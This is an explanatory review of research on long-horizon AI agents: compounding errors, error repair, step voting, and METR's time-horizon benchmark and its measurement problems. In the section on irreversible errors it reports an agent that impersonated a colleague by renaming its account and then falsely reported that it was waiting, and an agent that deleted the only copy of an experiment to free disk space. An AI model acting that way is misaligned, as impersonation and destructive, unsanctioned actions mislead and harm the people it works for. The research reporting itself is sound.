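With 40 trials, chance can move a score by 12 to 16 points. Scores on the variables puzzle match the formula's predictions within that margin. On the grid, accuracy fell faster than the formula predicts over the first 20 steps and then levelled off. Lucky answers may explain some of the levelling off, since about a fifth of Claude's correct answers on the grid came from faulty working.

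The formula predicted results poorly on a third type of puzzle, about alliances and rivalries among ten agents. Each new alliance can imply others, which the model must also work out. Of 2,000 attempts, 1,953 failed. Claude solved 35% of the five-step puzzles and 5% of the ten-step ones, while the formula predicted 48% and 23% based on its estimated step accuracy of 86.3%. One "step" may involve updating dozens of relationships, and the number probably grows as alliances accumulate. The error rate per step can therefore rise even if the model handles each relationship as reliably as before.

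Chapra and colleagues argue that the formula is generally too optimistic, because an early error corrupts everything after it. But if one error means failure, later errors cannot lower the success rate further. The models in the study were also fairly old, and none was a specialised reasoning model.

*Beyond Accuracy* (2026) found a sharper drop in accuracy when it tested seven older models on algebra problems with 1 to 12 dependent steps. Most solved every problem of up to four steps, but none solved any twelve-step problem. GPT-4o mini went from 100% at four steps to 0% at five. The paper attributes the collapse to compounding errors and gives an error rate of 5% per step as an example. But at that rate the models would have solved 54% of the twelve-step problems. The longer problems must have made the individual steps harder or exceeded what the models could keep track of.

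### Long tasks made of manageable parts

*LongCoT*, a benchmark of 2,500 problems in chemistry, mathematics, computer science, chess and logic, applies the same idea to much harder material. Each problem is short to state and has an answer that a program can check, but solving it takes tens to hundreds of thousands of tokens of reasoning across interdependent steps. Leading models could handle each step on its own, but when the benchmark was released, GPT 5.2 solved 9.8% of the problems and Gemini 3 Pro solved 6.1%.

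A constant error rate can produce scores this low. If a problem has 100 steps and a single error makes the answer wrong, a steady accuracy of 97.7% per step gives a score of 9.8%. These problems also require models to plan their route, which the running-sum task does not. A low score could come from poor planning, a rising error rate or the compounding of a constant one, and the overall score isn't enough to tell which.

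*UltraHorizon* (Luo, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) tested agents in three simulated worlds whose rules they had to discover by experiment. In one, an agent moves around a ten-by-ten grid containing five letters, each with a hidden effect on its score or energy. Landing on A, for instance, adds two points if the agent's step count is divisible by three and subtracts one otherwise. The other two worlds involve transforming sequences of letters and breeding alien organisms. Runs averaged more than 60 tool calls in the standard setting and more than 400 in the heaviest. The best of five models averaged 14.33 points out of 100, and 33 human participants averaged 26.52.

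To test whether length was the problem, Luo and colleagues varied the number of hidden rules in the grid from one to five and set no limit on how long the agent, GLM-4.5, could explore. They scored it on the share of rules it identified. The third column below is that score multiplied by the number of rules.

| Hidden rules | Score | Average number of rules found | Average tool calls |
|---|---|---|---|
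| 1 | 34.4% | 0.34 | 46 |
| 2 | 14.1% | 0.28 | 70 |
| 3 | 9.4% | 0.28 | 84 |
| 4 | 7.0% | 0.28 | 87 |
| 5 | 5.6% | 0.28 | 88 |

Luo and colleagues conclude from the falling score that length could be the main bottleneck, but the number of rules found barely changed. An agent that found one rule in just over a quarter of its runs, and never a second, would produce almost exactly these scores. The compounding formula doesn't apply because the agent earned credit for each rule separately. If it had kept the same chance of finding each rule, its score would have stayed at 34%. The agent got almost nothing from its extra exploration, which is a different problem from making more errors per step.

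But its behaviour sometimes resembles self-conditioning. Luo and colleagues found that agents often stuck with an early assumption or routine. In the breeding world, DeepSeek-V3 spent dozens of steps crossing blue organisms with white ones and writing nearly identical notes about the results.

### Training on short and long tasks

Agents are also harder to train on longer tasks. In *On Training Large Language Models for Long-Horizon Tasks* (ICML 2026), Kim, Cho and colleagues built sets of tasks from Sudoku, the sliding-block puzzle Rush Hour, and web navigation. The tasks in each set had the same rules and required the same reasoning, differing only in the number of actions. Increasing that number was enough by itself to make training severely unstable.

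Compounding explains much of this. In reinforcement learning, the model tries a task repeatedly, and training strengthens whatever led to a reward. Suppose the reward comes only at the end and an untrained model gets each move right half the time. It will complete a five-move puzzle in about 3% of attempts but a fifteen-move puzzle in 0.003%, so it has almost no successes to learn from on the longer puzzle. *Agentic ESOpt* (2026) found the same trend when it compared Sudoku puzzles that needed 5, 10 and 15 moves. *h1* (2025) proves, for a simplified model, that the learning signal shrinks exponentially with task length. It recommends starting with short problems and chaining them into longer ones.

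Kim and colleagues made training more stable by reducing the number of decisions, either by letting the agent bundle several moves into one action or by dividing the goal into subgoals. In the formula, bundling reduces the number of steps *n* and need not change the error rate ε. They also found that agents trained on shorter versions of a task could often complete longer versions without further training, which they call horizon generalization.

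Step accuracy measured on short tasks doesn't always hold on longer ones. *State Representation Shapes Long-Horizon Agent Learning and Transfer* (2026) trained a 1.7-billion-parameter model on worked examples of four-step tasks until it completed all of them. The model then completed only 25% of eight-step tasks and no sixteen-step tasks. When every earlier step was correct, its accuracy on steps beyond the fourth was 68.8% in the eight-step tasks and 50.4% in the sixteen-step ones. Self-conditioning can't explain those errors, because the model had made no earlier mistakes. Four perfect steps followed by four at 68.8% give a success rate of 22%, close to the measured 25%. Multiplying step accuracies therefore worked for the eight-step tasks, but using the accuracy from the four-step tasks would have predicted perfect scores at every length. Training the model directly on the longer tasks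 changed the result, so at least some of the rise in errors came from what the model had practised.

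## Catching errors before they end the task

The calculations so far treat a single error as fatal. In practice, agents sometimes catch their mistakes and repair them. If an agent notices and undoes a share *r* of its errors, only the remaining errors can end the task, so the effective error rate is ε(1 − *r*). The horizon becomes

*H* ≈ ln(1/*s*) / (ε(1 − *r*))

The table applies this to an agent that makes an error on 1% of its steps.

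| Share of errors repaired | Effective error rate | 50% horizon (steps) |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1% | 69 |
| 50% | 0.5% | 138 |
| 90% | 0.1% | 693 |
| 95% | 0.05% | 1,386 |
| 99% | 0.01% | 6,931 |

Repairing 90% of errors lengthens the horizon tenfold, as much as cutting the error rate from 1% to 0.1% would. Repairs add few steps when errors are rare. If each repair takes five steps, a 100-step task needs about five extra steps.

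Better recovery could also make returns to compute accelerate. Suppose, as an invented example, that each tenfold increase in compute halves ε, which would double the horizon if *r* stayed fixed. If *r* also rises from 0 to 20%, then to 60% and then to 90%, the horizon grows by factors of 2.5, 4 and 8. The acceleration depends on *r* rising in that pattern. If the unrepaired share of errors instead fell as a power law in compute, each tenfold increase would more than double the horizon, but always by the same factor.

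Checking can also do harm, because an agent may "correct" steps that were right. If it spoils a share *f* of its correct steps, the error rate becomes roughly ε(1 − *r*) + *f*. With ε at 1% and *r* at 90%, spoiling 1% of correct steps gives an error rate of 1.1%, slightly worse than the 1% without checking. *The Horizon Gap* (2026), a survey of research on long tasks, reports that models do not reliably become more accurate when they correct their own reasoning without outside feedback, and can get worse.

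Sinha and colleagues told models to recheck the running sum on every turn. Gemma 3 models improved at first, but the checking used up their context and their accuracy collapsed sooner than without it. Qwen3 reasoning models barely improved and sometimes made arithmetic mistakes while rechecking.

### What makes an error repairable

To repair an error, an agent needs a signal that something is wrong, a state it can return to, and enough time to act.

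Software tasks often provide a signal that something is wrong, such as a failing test, even when the agent believes its code is correct. *Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable* (Rahman, Kim and colleagues, 2026) studied 2,518 agent runs in which annotators had marked the first mistake. In software engineering, agents did not catch the mistake through their own reasoning in 76% of cases, yet they solved the task 72% of the time. On a benchmark of varied command-line tasks, agents usually noticed the mistake but solved the task only 19% of the time.

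The researchers attribute the difference to feedback from tests, though the two sets of tasks also differed in other ways. These figures are success rates for whole runs. An agent that recovers from its first mistake must also recover from any later ones, so *r*, the share of individual errors repaired, could be higher. If *r* equaled these rates, recovery would lengthen the horizon by a factor of 3.6 in software engineering and only 1.2 at the command line.

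The time available to catch an error can be short. *Failure as a Process* (Zhao, Li and colleagues, 2026) examined 1,184 failed runs by coding agents built on seven models, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4. In half the runs, the agent had made its decisive error by step 7. By about step 12, half had passed the point of no return, after which the agent never recovered, though recovery may still have been possible. Visible evidence of failure had appeared in half the runs only by about step 16. A test that runs only at the end of a task would often come too late for these agents.

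An agent can easily return a file under version control to an earlier state, but it is hard to undo an email. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Wang, Wen and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that had to ask a colleague named Alex Turner where some code was. The agent renamed its own chat account "Alex Turner", sent the question to someone else, and spent the remaining 81 turns reporting that it was waiting for a reply. Returning the agent's memory to an earlier state would not have changed the account's name back.

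An agent may not know whether an action took effect. If a payment goes through but the confirmation is lost, an agent that sees a timeout and tries again will charge the customer twice. *UndoBench* (Sah, Sah and colleagues, 2026) tested two small open models in this situation. The models completed 83.5% of runs when nothing went wrong. When a confirmation was lost, they recovered in 46.7% of the cases they could otherwise complete. Simply retrying produced duplicate effects in 53.3% of trials.

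The remedy was an idempotency key, a label that lets the server recognise a repeated request and ignore it. With these keys, success at renewing a subscription after a lost confirmation rose from 40% to 100%. But only three of the twelve workflows tested ran on servers that supported them, so recovery across all twelve rose less, from 42.8% to 53.5%. An agent's *r* can therefore vary greatly from one server to another.

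Irreversible actions seem to be rare. According to Digital Watch's *AI agent autonomy rises as users gain trust in Anthropic’s Claude Code*, Anthropic found that most of its coding agent's actions were low-risk and reversible, and only a tiny fraction could not be undone. But if even 2% of an agent's errors are irreversible and fatal, *r* cannot exceed 98%, and recovery can lengthen the horizon at most fiftyfold.

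Some irreversible errors don't count as failures. Rahman and colleagues found 65 unsafe actions in their runs, three quarters of them irreversible. One agent, short of disk space, deleted the only copy of a long-running experiment, and the benchmark still scored the run as solved. That run would count as a success in any horizon based on such scores.

### How often agents repair their mistakes

Errors are common enough that recovery matters in most long runs. *ReflectPO* (2026) found explicit errors in 79% of a small model's runs on one benchmark of multi-turn tool use and in 96% on another.

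Duan, Jia and colleagues (2026), in *When to Intervene?*, measured something close to *r*. They identified 1,403 errors in 1,259 agent runs and checked whether the agent later resolved each one without help. Agents repaired 54.8% of errors in tasks on a simulated desktop computer and 32.8% in web tasks. Half of the repairs took at most two steps on the desktop and three on the web, but the slowest took 78.

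The repair rate also differed between models. On the desktop tasks, Claude 3.7 Sonnet repaired 45.6% of its errors, Kimi K2.5 repaired 60.9% and Claude Sonnet 4.5 repaired 65.9%. By the formula, Claude Sonnet 4.5's higher repair rate would make its horizon 1.6 times as long as Claude 3.7 Sonnet's, even if it made as many errors. This comparison covers only two models and doesn't show how much of the improvement came from compute.

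Agents completed 60% of the tasks in which they repaired every error, 18% of those in which they repaired some, and 21% of those in which they repaired none. Partial repair was no better than none, which is what the formula predicts if one remaining error is enough to make a task fail. But the formula doesn't explain all of the results. A fifth of the runs with no repairs succeeded, so some errors must have been harmless, and 40% of the fully repaired runs failed, so some runs must have failed for reasons the annotators did not label as errors. Easier tasks may also have errors that are easier to fix.

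Rahman and colleagues reached a more pessimistic result because they counted a recovery only when the agent went on to solve the whole task. Agents did so in 30.5% of the runs that contained a mistake, and in 38.5% they never noticed the first one. When nothing in the environment had visibly broken, they caught it in only about one run in seven.

Their errors also came in clusters. In software engineering, 3.0% of steps were wrong after a correct step and 40.4% after a wrong one. At the command line, the figures were 5.3% and 58.1%. This pattern could come from self-conditioning, a broken file that spoils every later step, or a mixture of easy and hard tasks. Whatever the cause, clustering makes an average error rate misleading, because ten errors spread over ten runs can ruin all ten, but only one run if they all fall in it.

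Agents often fail to act on evidence of an error. Wang and colleagues studied 95 failed runs by teams of agents. In 72% of them, evidence against the error appeared before the run failed, but in 88% of those cases no agent acted on it. Because the sample excludes runs that agents rescued, it can't be used to estimate *r*. Restoring the agents' own state to just before the error would have been enough to recover 35 of the 95 runs. In 56, the error came from a plan or policy that the restored agents would have followed again.

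A restored agent therefore needs information about why the last attempt failed. *AgentRewind* (Zhuang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) saves the agent's context together with its environment, and lets the agent return to an earlier point with information from the abandoned attempt. This raised success rates across several models.

Another model could watch for mistakes, but locating them is hard. Rahman and colleagues tested six leading models, and the best one identified the step where the first mistake occurred in under a third of failed runs. A model with 4 billion parameters did better after they trained it for this task, so detection may improve without larger models.

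Avoiding errors and repairing them also seem to be partly separate abilities. Schweim and Ahmad had ten models extend and reorganise a growing Python program through a chain of tasks. After each task, the program was checked with unit tests, small programs that test code, and a model that failed got one chance to fix its work. How long a chain a model completed was only partly correlated with how often it recovered. GPT-5 completed the longest chains and recovered most often, but some smaller models recovered well despite completing chains of only moderate length. A forecast based on accuracy alone could therefore underestimate how far such models would get in work with good tests.

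### Voting on each step

An agent can also reduce errors without detecting them, by attempting each step several times and taking the most common answer. Suppose each attempt is wrong with probability ε = 1%, independently of the others. A majority of three is wrong only if at least two attempts are wrong, which happens with probability 3ε² − 2ε³, or about 0.03%. The 50% horizon rises from 69 steps to about 2,300, using three times the computation per step.

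This depends on the voters' errors being independent. *Selective Verification in Multi-Agent Orchestration with Large Language Models* (2026) models correlated errors with a "shared failure" that raises every voter's error rate at once. If one step in a thousand misleads every attempt in the same way, adding votes cannot raise the 693-step limit set by that 0.1% error floor.

*Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues, 2025) used voting to solve the Towers of Hanoi with 20 disks. The puzzle is to move a stack of disks from one peg to another, one at a time, without placing a larger disk on a smaller one. With 20 disks it takes 1,048,575 moves.

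Their system, MAKER, made a separate call to a model for every move. Each call contained the strategy, the previous move and the current position of the disks, and asked for the next move and the resulting position. The model never saw the rest of the history, so earlier confusion could not build up in its context. MAKER kept sampling answers until one was three votes ahead of every other. It also discarded answers that were very long or wrongly formatted, since these often came from confused reasoning. Using GPT-4.1 mini, a small model without extended reasoning, it completed every move correctly.

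If the right answer has probability *p* and competes with a single wrong one, a rule that requires a lead of *k* votes chooses correctly with probability

*p*^*k* / (*p*^*k* + (1 − *p*)^*k*)

| Lead required (*k*) | Chance of choosing wrongly, if *p* = 99% | 50% horizon (steps) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 69 |
| 2 | 0.01% | about 6,800 |
| 3 | 0.0001% | about 670,000 |
| 4 | 0.000001% | about 67 million |

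Each extra vote in the required lead makes the horizon about 99 times longer and adds only about one more sample per step. A developer would need almost 10,000 times the compute to cut errors that much through training, under a power law with α = 0.5. The required lead grows only with the logarithm of the number of steps *s*, so the total number of samples grows as *s* × ln(*s*), slightly faster than the length of the task.

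The compute needed rises much faster if each call covers several moves, because two answers count as the same vote only if they match on every move. At 99% accuracy per move, reaching the same lead in votes takes about 2.7 times as much compute per move with 100-move calls as with single-move calls, and about 23,000 times as much with 1,000-move calls.

The method therefore needs a task that someone can divide into tiny steps, with answers simple enough to compare. At each step, the model must also be more likely to give the right answer than any particular wrong one. Towers of Hanoi fits these conditions unusually well. The researchers supplied the strategy, and when the model attempted the same 10,000 moves in two trials, it never got a move wrong both times. An ordinary program can also solve the puzzle, but Meyerson and colleagues chose it to test execution. They leave open which important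 problems can be divided this way.

*LEAD* (Pushkin and Abbé, 2026) describes a much shorter puzzle on which the method fails. In Checkers Jumping, the player swaps two rows of pieces by sliding and jumping them. Models made almost no errors on most moves, but on a few they were wrong more than half the time. On those moves, extra votes make the right answer less likely to win. If each vote has a 40% chance of being right, the right answer wins 23% of the time when the winner must lead by three votes, and under 2% when it must lead by ten. With 11 pieces on each side, voting raised the success rate of o4-mini, a small reasoning model, from 14% to 76%. With 12 pieces, the puzzle takes only 168 moves, but o4-mini with voting solved it 16% of the time.

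Pushkin and Abbé's own system has the model work out the next eight moves whenever its votes disagree, since a bad move may become apparent from what follows. It solved the 12-piece puzzle 56% of the time and the 13-piece one 76% of the time. Different models also did poorly on different moves, so a vote among several models might avoid some of the shared errors.

Voting helped Sinha and colleagues much less than it helped MAKER. On each turn of their running-sum task, they took several answers from the 12-billion-parameter Gemma 3 model, using about as many tokens in total as one answer with written reasoning. The majority answer was only slightly more reliable than a single one, less reliable than a larger model's answer, and far less reliable than the same model's answer when it reasoned step by step. One likely reason is that without reasoning the models could not reliably add even two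 numbers to the sum in a single turn, and voting doesn't help when the model rarely produces the right answer. The votes also shared the same conversation history, including any earlier mistakes, while MAKER gave each call only the information it needed for the next move.

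## Human working time as the measure of task length

Most real tasks have no definite number of steps, unlike puzzles, where the researcher who builds the puzzle decides what counts as a step. Counting an agent's actions doesn't give a fixed number either, because an agent that makes mistakes takes more actions. Wang and colleagues note that repeated failures can turn a task of twenty operations into one of eighty. METR instead measures a task by how long it takes a skilled person, which stays the same whichever agent attempts it.

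### From timed attempts to a horizon

Kwa and colleagues used the times of people who had about five years' experience on average in software engineering, machine learning or cybersecurity. For most tasks they worked in the same computing environment as the agents, while software recorded their screens to prevent cheating. They earned bonuses for finishing and for being faster than others.

A task's length is the geometric mean of the times people took to complete it successfully. If one person takes an hour and another takes four, the geometric mean is two hours (the square root of 1 × 4), while the ordinary average is two and a half. Kwa and colleagues chose the geometric mean because a few people take far longer than the rest and because it predicted the agents' results better.

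Each agent then attempts each task several times. The original study used eight runs per task, and METR now uses six. Every run counts as a success or a failure. If a task has a graded score, the pass mark is set by human performance. METR then fits a logistic curve, which is S-shaped, to each agent's results:

P(success) = 1 / (1 + *e*^(−β × (log₂ *h* − log₂ *t*)))

Here *t* is the time the task takes a human, *h* is the agent's 50% horizon, and β is how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. When *t* equals *h*, the exponent is zero and the formula gives a success probability of one half. Each doubling of task length divides the odds of success by *e*^β. On METR's tasks, β averages about 0.6, so each doubling divides the odds by about 1.8.

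The table shows two hypothetical agents that both have a 50% horizon of one hour.

| Human time | Success rate if β = 0.6 | Success rate if β = 0.25 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 minute | 97% | 81% |
| 15 minutes | 77% | 62% |
| 1 hour | 50% | 50% |
| 4 hours | 23% | 38% |
| 8 hours | 14% | 32% |

At the 80% horizon, the odds of success are 4 to 1, so β × (log₂ *h* − log₂ *t*) must equal ln(4), or 1.386. With β at 0.6, the task must be 2.3 doublings shorter than an hour, or about 12 minutes long. With β at 0.25, it must be 5.5 doublings shorter, or little more than a minute long.

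The slope therefore fixes the ratio between the two horizons. In a January 2026 note for METR, Thomas Kwa warned that the 80% horizon is not a fully independent measurement, because the curve has only two adjustable numbers. If an agent gets better at very long tasks, its fitted curve can flatten, which lowers its 80% horizon even if it does no worse on short tasks. Other curves could also fit the data, and the choice of curve affects the 80% horizon more than the 50% one.

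Estimates of the 50% horizon are imprecise. METR's estimate for Claude Opus 4.5 was 4 hours 49 minutes, with a 95% confidence interval from 1 hour 49 minutes to 20 hours 25 minutes. Kwa wrote that he had "no idea" whether the true figure was 3.5 or 6.5 hours.

### The task suites

The first version had 170 tasks, nearly all from three collections:

- SWAA has 66 questions that take people between 1 and 30 seconds, such as choosing which of four files probably contains a password.
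- HCAST supplied 97 tasks in software, machine learning, cybersecurity and general reasoning, lasting from a minute to about 30 hours.
- RE-Bench has seven machine-learning research problems, all rated at eight hours.

METR wrote SWAA because early models such as GPT-3 failed every task longer than a minute, so the other collections could not measure them. The collections also measure human time slightly differently. METR staff did the SWAA questions in a web app that started timing only after they had read the general instructions. On RE-Bench, people had eight hours to get the best score they could and were allowed to use AI tools. The eight-hour rating is therefore the session length, and the pass mark is the average score of people who worked seven to nine hours.

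For its second version, Time Horizon 1.1, METR added 73 tasks, removed 15 and revised 53, bringing the total to 228 tasks. The number rated at eight hours or more rose from 14 to 31, but METR had timed people on only five of those 31.

Some horizons changed a lot as a result. GPT-5's rose from 2 hours 18 minutes to 3 hours 34 minutes, and that of a late-2023 version of GPT-4 fell from 8.5 minutes to 3.6, although the models had not changed. METR attributes the differences mainly to the new mix of tasks and to chance, and less to new testing software. A horizon thus describes an agent's performance on a particular set of tasks, and comparing horizons from different sets can be misleading.

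Many of the tasks also resemble one another, so there are fewer distinct tasks than the total. METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) groups them into about 80 families of one to 20 similar tasks. To stop large families from dominating, METR weights each task by one over the square root of its family's size, so a family of four crossword tasks counts as two tasks.

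Few tasks fall at any one length. *How to game the METR plot*, a forum post, counts only 14 between one and four hours, the range that mattered most for the leading models of 2025. METR considers estimates above 16 hours unreliable on the 228-task suite. Its November 2026 update added tasks with much longer estimated human times and tasks that are more open-ended, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026).

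### What human time stands for

Human time is a useful measure only if it predicts where agents fail. Kwa and colleagues averaged each task's success rate across models and compared it with the logarithm of the task's human time. Longer tasks had lower success rates, with a correlation of −0.91, so human time accounted for about 83% of the variation. The results of pairs of models correlated less strongly with each other, at 0.73 on average.

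That is strong evidence, though both figures slightly overstate how well human time predicts model performance. An average over many models is less noisy, and so easier to predict, than one model's results. The tasks also range from seconds to more than a day, and almost any sensible measure of size would separate picking out a file from a day of research. Within a narrower range the relationship can be weak, as in the flat stretch Fithian found between 2 and 30 minutes.

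Some tasks are also harder than the human time they take would suggest, often for several models at once. After Kwa and colleagues adjusted for task length, the models' results still had an average correlation of 0.40 with one another.

Kwa and colleagues watched recordings of 50 attempts and found that, on tasks of 5 to 15 minutes, people spent between 25% and 75% of their time reading the instructions or working out how to submit an answer. People also spent more than a quarter of their time reminding themselves of relevant facts that models usually know already, such as how to set up port forwarding, a way of routing network traffic. Typing also takes people time, but it hardly slows an agent.

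Two one-hour tasks can therefore be very different. One might consist of 200 easy edits, while the other depends on a single idea that takes 50 minutes to find. Compounding errors are mainly a risk in the first. An agent that couldn't come up with the idea would fail the second, however rarely it made small mistakes.

How the number of steps in a task grows with human time affects how much a lower error rate lengthens an agent's horizon. Suppose the number of steps, *n*, grows as a power of human time, *t*, so that *n* = *a* × *t*^*b*. Under the compounding formula, halving the error rate per step doubles the number of steps an agent can complete in sequence, which multiplies its horizon in hours by 2^(1/*b*).

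| *b* | Steps per hour as tasks get longer | Effect of halving the error rate on the horizon in hours |
|---|---|---|
| 1.25 | Rise | × 1.7 |
| 1 | Stay the same | × 2 |
| 0.8 | Fall | × 2.4 |
| 0.5 | Fall steeply | × 4 |

If people spend more of their time thinking on longer tasks, *b* is below 1, and horizons measured in hours grow faster than horizons measured in steps. If *b* also fell as tasks got longer, a steady decline in errors would look like accelerating progress. The data that Fithian analysed can't show whether *b* behaves this way, because they include each run's agent, task, outcome and human time but not the number of steps required.

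Experiments with exact step counts don't measure how long the steps would take a human. *Within-task hazards of AI agents* (2026) gave models tasks with a set number of steps, and it acknowledges that applying the result to METR's data "needs a bridge" from steps to human time.

*OSWorld 2.0* (2026) comes closer to building one. It tests agents on long computer tasks, and two annotators recorded how long each task should take a skilled user. Agents took more steps on tasks with longer human times, as the step-counting model would predict, but success did not follow human time as closely. Of the tasks with human times over two hours, 76% were hard for agents, compared with 57% of those between 30 minutes and two hours and 44% of those under 30 minutes. Many quick tasks were hard because agents struggled to read the screen and interact with it. The steps counted were those the agents actually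 took, so the counts may have risen partly because agents made more mistakes on longer tasks.

### Tasks that cannot be divided

The compounding formula applies whenever the agent has to get every problem right, even if the problems have nothing to do with each other. It therefore doesn't depend on METR's rule that a thousand separate one-hour maths problems still count as a one-hour task.

The rule also requires later parts of a task to depend on earlier ones. Horizons on METR's tasks therefore reflect an agent's ability to keep track of its work as well as its accuracy on single steps. If a task were a thousand separate problems, a developer could start each one with an empty context, which would remove one of the causes of rising error rates found in the running-sum experiments.

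The rule becomes harder to apply as tasks get longer. Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, observes that several people can hardly share the work of debugging one failing test, because each action depends on the last. A day-long job, such as writing a simple browser game, is a little easier to divide, though its parts keep affecting one another. A month-long project may benefit from being split up, and people nearly always split projects that take years of work. Cotra suggests that many large software projects might be collections of tasks that each take a few weeks.

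If so, there may be few truly long tasks to measure. An agent that could reliably complete 80-hour tasks might make progress on a project of any size, with some copies dividing up the work and others doing it. Cotra doubts that this would fully work, because dividing a six-month project so cleanly might itself take two months. Her METR colleague Tom Cunningham has proposed measuring difficulty by the calendar time a large team would need. Work that many people can do at once would then no longer count as long, but METR would have to time teams, which would cost even more than timing individuals.

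### Horizons in other kinds of work

In July 2025, METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* tested whether human time also works as a measure outside METR's own tasks by applying the logistic curve to nine existing benchmarks. It excluded a benchmark from the main analysis if more than half the models had a slope below 0.25. At that slope, doubling the length of a task multiplies the odds of failure by only 1.28, so the horizon is a poor guide to what an agent can do.

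Video-MME, a set of questions about videos, failed the test. Gemini 1.5 Pro correctly answered 82% of questions for videos under two minutes long and 67% for videos of 30 to 60 minutes. Extending that trend would give the model a horizon of more than 1,000 minutes of video. METR also tried measuring length by only the parts of a video needed to answer the question, using another benchmark and GPT-4o mini. The success rate fell by about 0.9 percentage points with each doubling of this length, which was too small to distinguish from no effect.

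METR suspects that a longer video doesn't add steps, because the questions stay about the same length. If that is right, the failure supports the step-counting model. But video length was a poor substitute for human time, since a person can skip through an hour-long video to find the relevant scene. Price was another poor substitute. On SWE-Lancer, a collection of freelance programming jobs, the model o1 did not do significantly worse on jobs that paid more, and six months later Kwa still didn't know why.

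The link between task length and difficulty on a benchmark can also weaken as models improve. On GPQA Diamond, a set of difficult science questions, longer questions seemed harder for GPT-4 Turbo but were hardly harder for Gemini 2.5 Pro, which answered most questions correctly. On LiveCodeBench, a set of programming problems, success rates fell much more steeply with task length than on METR's tasks. For the slopes to match, the hard problems would have to take people about 40 times as long as the easy ones, which METR thinks unlikely. The hard problems are probably harder in ways that human time doesn't fully measure.

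Where the measure worked, horizons differed greatly between domains. In science questions, maths contests and programming, the best models of 2025 had 50% horizons ranging from 50 to more than 200 minutes, doubling every two to six months. In tasks done through a computer's screen, horizons were 40 to 100 times shorter but doubled at a similar pace. In a sample of failed runs on OSWorld, the predecessor of *OSWorld 2.0*, more than 75% included inaccurate mouse clicks. A click takes a person about a second, so human time does little to predict that kind of difficulty.

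Tesla's self-driving software improved much more slowly, with its horizon doubling about every 20 months. METR counted an hour of driving without the driver taking over as success at an hour-long task. It multiplied the average time between takeovers by ln(2), or about 0.693, to get the 50% horizon. This calculation is the compounding formula with minutes in place of steps, and it assumes the risk of failure stays constant throughout a drive.

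Most of the human times in the study were rough. Kwa used his own practice for job interviews to estimate that easy, medium and hard programming problems take 8, 20 and 40 minutes. He timed himself on one set of maths problems and got 24 of 28 right. A critic writing at Transformer, a publication about AI, objected that the agreement between domains is weaker evidence than it looks because the benchmarks share faults: many of the times are guesses, the tasks are similarly unrealistic, and AI companies train their models intensively for all of them. The objection is strongest against the similar growth rates. Shared faults would not easily explain why horizons were 40 to 100 times shorter in one domain than in another.

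### Failed attempts and missing context

METR bases a task's length only on the time people take in successful attempts. About 460 attempts at HCAST tasks produced 286 usable successes, and on longer tasks people often failed more than half the time. If the people who would have needed the most time tend to give up, the average time of those who finish underestimates the task's length, and therefore agents' time horizons.

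Kwa and colleagues left out people's failed attempts because many had causes that don't apply to agents. Some people lacked the relevant expertise, and the payment scheme encouraged others to guess or give up early so they could move on to a task where they expected to earn more. The researchers calculated a 50% horizon of only about an hour and a half for the people themselves, although the pay covered up to eight hours on a task. They consider this horizon artificially low.

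Another forum post, *Is METR Underestimating LLM Time Horizons?*, argues that these human success rates, though imperfect, are a better standard than a fixed 50%. Fewer people succeed as tasks get longer, so an agent that succeeds on 40% of very long tasks could be doing as well as a person.

*Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) found that taking failed attempts into account raised horizons by 28% to 47%. A systematic error in human times as large as the typical difference between people would move horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. Doubling times changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis. But the data did not allow a test of whether METR gave its hardest tasks to its strongest people. If it did, the times for those tasks are too short compared with the rest, which could change the doubling time.

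The people METR timed also lacked the background knowledge of someone who does the job every day. Kwa and colleagues had contractors and regular maintainers fix problems in METR's own code. One bug took a maintainer 5 minutes and a contractor 81. Adding the same number of simple comments to ten files took a maintainer less than 5 minutes and a contractor 93. On the four problems with times for both groups, contractors took 5 to 18 times as long. At those ratios, a task that takes a contractor two hours would take a maintainer 7 to 24 minutes.

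Agents' results on these problems fitted the contractors' times better than the maintainers'. METR therefore advises thinking of a two-hour task as one that a new employee or freelancer could finish in two hours. However, the contractors were probably better than the average software engineer, which shortens the measured times. Kwa adds that top engineers, such as those at AI companies, would be faster still.

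He replies to such objections that METR had to make judgement calls, and that making them consistently mattered most. Using the ordinary average instead of the geometric mean, for example, would increase task lengths by about 25%. An error that multiplies every task's length by the same factor multiplies every horizon by that factor too, but does not change the doubling time. It does shift the date when agents are forecast to reach a given length. If horizons double every seven months, a fivefold error moves that date by about 16 months.

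### Estimated times for long tasks

An error in the time estimates that varies with task length can change the doubling time. Kwa and colleagues found an example in SWE-bench Verified, a set of real software problems with time estimates from annotators. For problems marked as taking less than 15 minutes, they used a typical time of 3.9 minutes. When they timed people on four of these problems, the attempts took 8, 26, 67 and 84 minutes.

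Underestimating how long the easy problems take people made weak models look weaker than they were. Claude 3 Opus had a horizon of 0.8 minutes on SWE-bench Verified and 6.4 minutes on METR's tasks, while the stronger o1 had horizons of 51 and 39 minutes. The horizon therefore appeared to double about every 70 days on SWE-bench Verified, compared with every 104 days on METR's tasks over a similar period.

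Experts estimated the lengths of 29% of the 228 tasks in METR's suite, but that share rises to 84% (26 of 31) among tasks rated at eight hours or more. In the original study, METR based its estimates partly on the time staff took when checking a task and partly on similar tasks that people had completed.

Some researchers have tried to do without human timing. *WeirdML Time Horizons* uses a language model's estimates of how long a typical AI researcher would take. *BRIDGE* (2026) infers a task's difficulty from how well models perform on it, then converts difficulty into human time using tasks with known human times. This makes it much easier to add benchmarks. But the converted times can't provide independent evidence that agents fail more often on longer tasks, because the method assigns longer times to tasks on which models perform worse.

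Kwa accepts that many of the human times are estimates and that each timed task had few attempts. In the original study, adding random errors to the human times hardly changed the trend. He also argues that errors related to task length would have little effect on the doubling time, because the longest tasks are about 10,000 times as long as the shortest.

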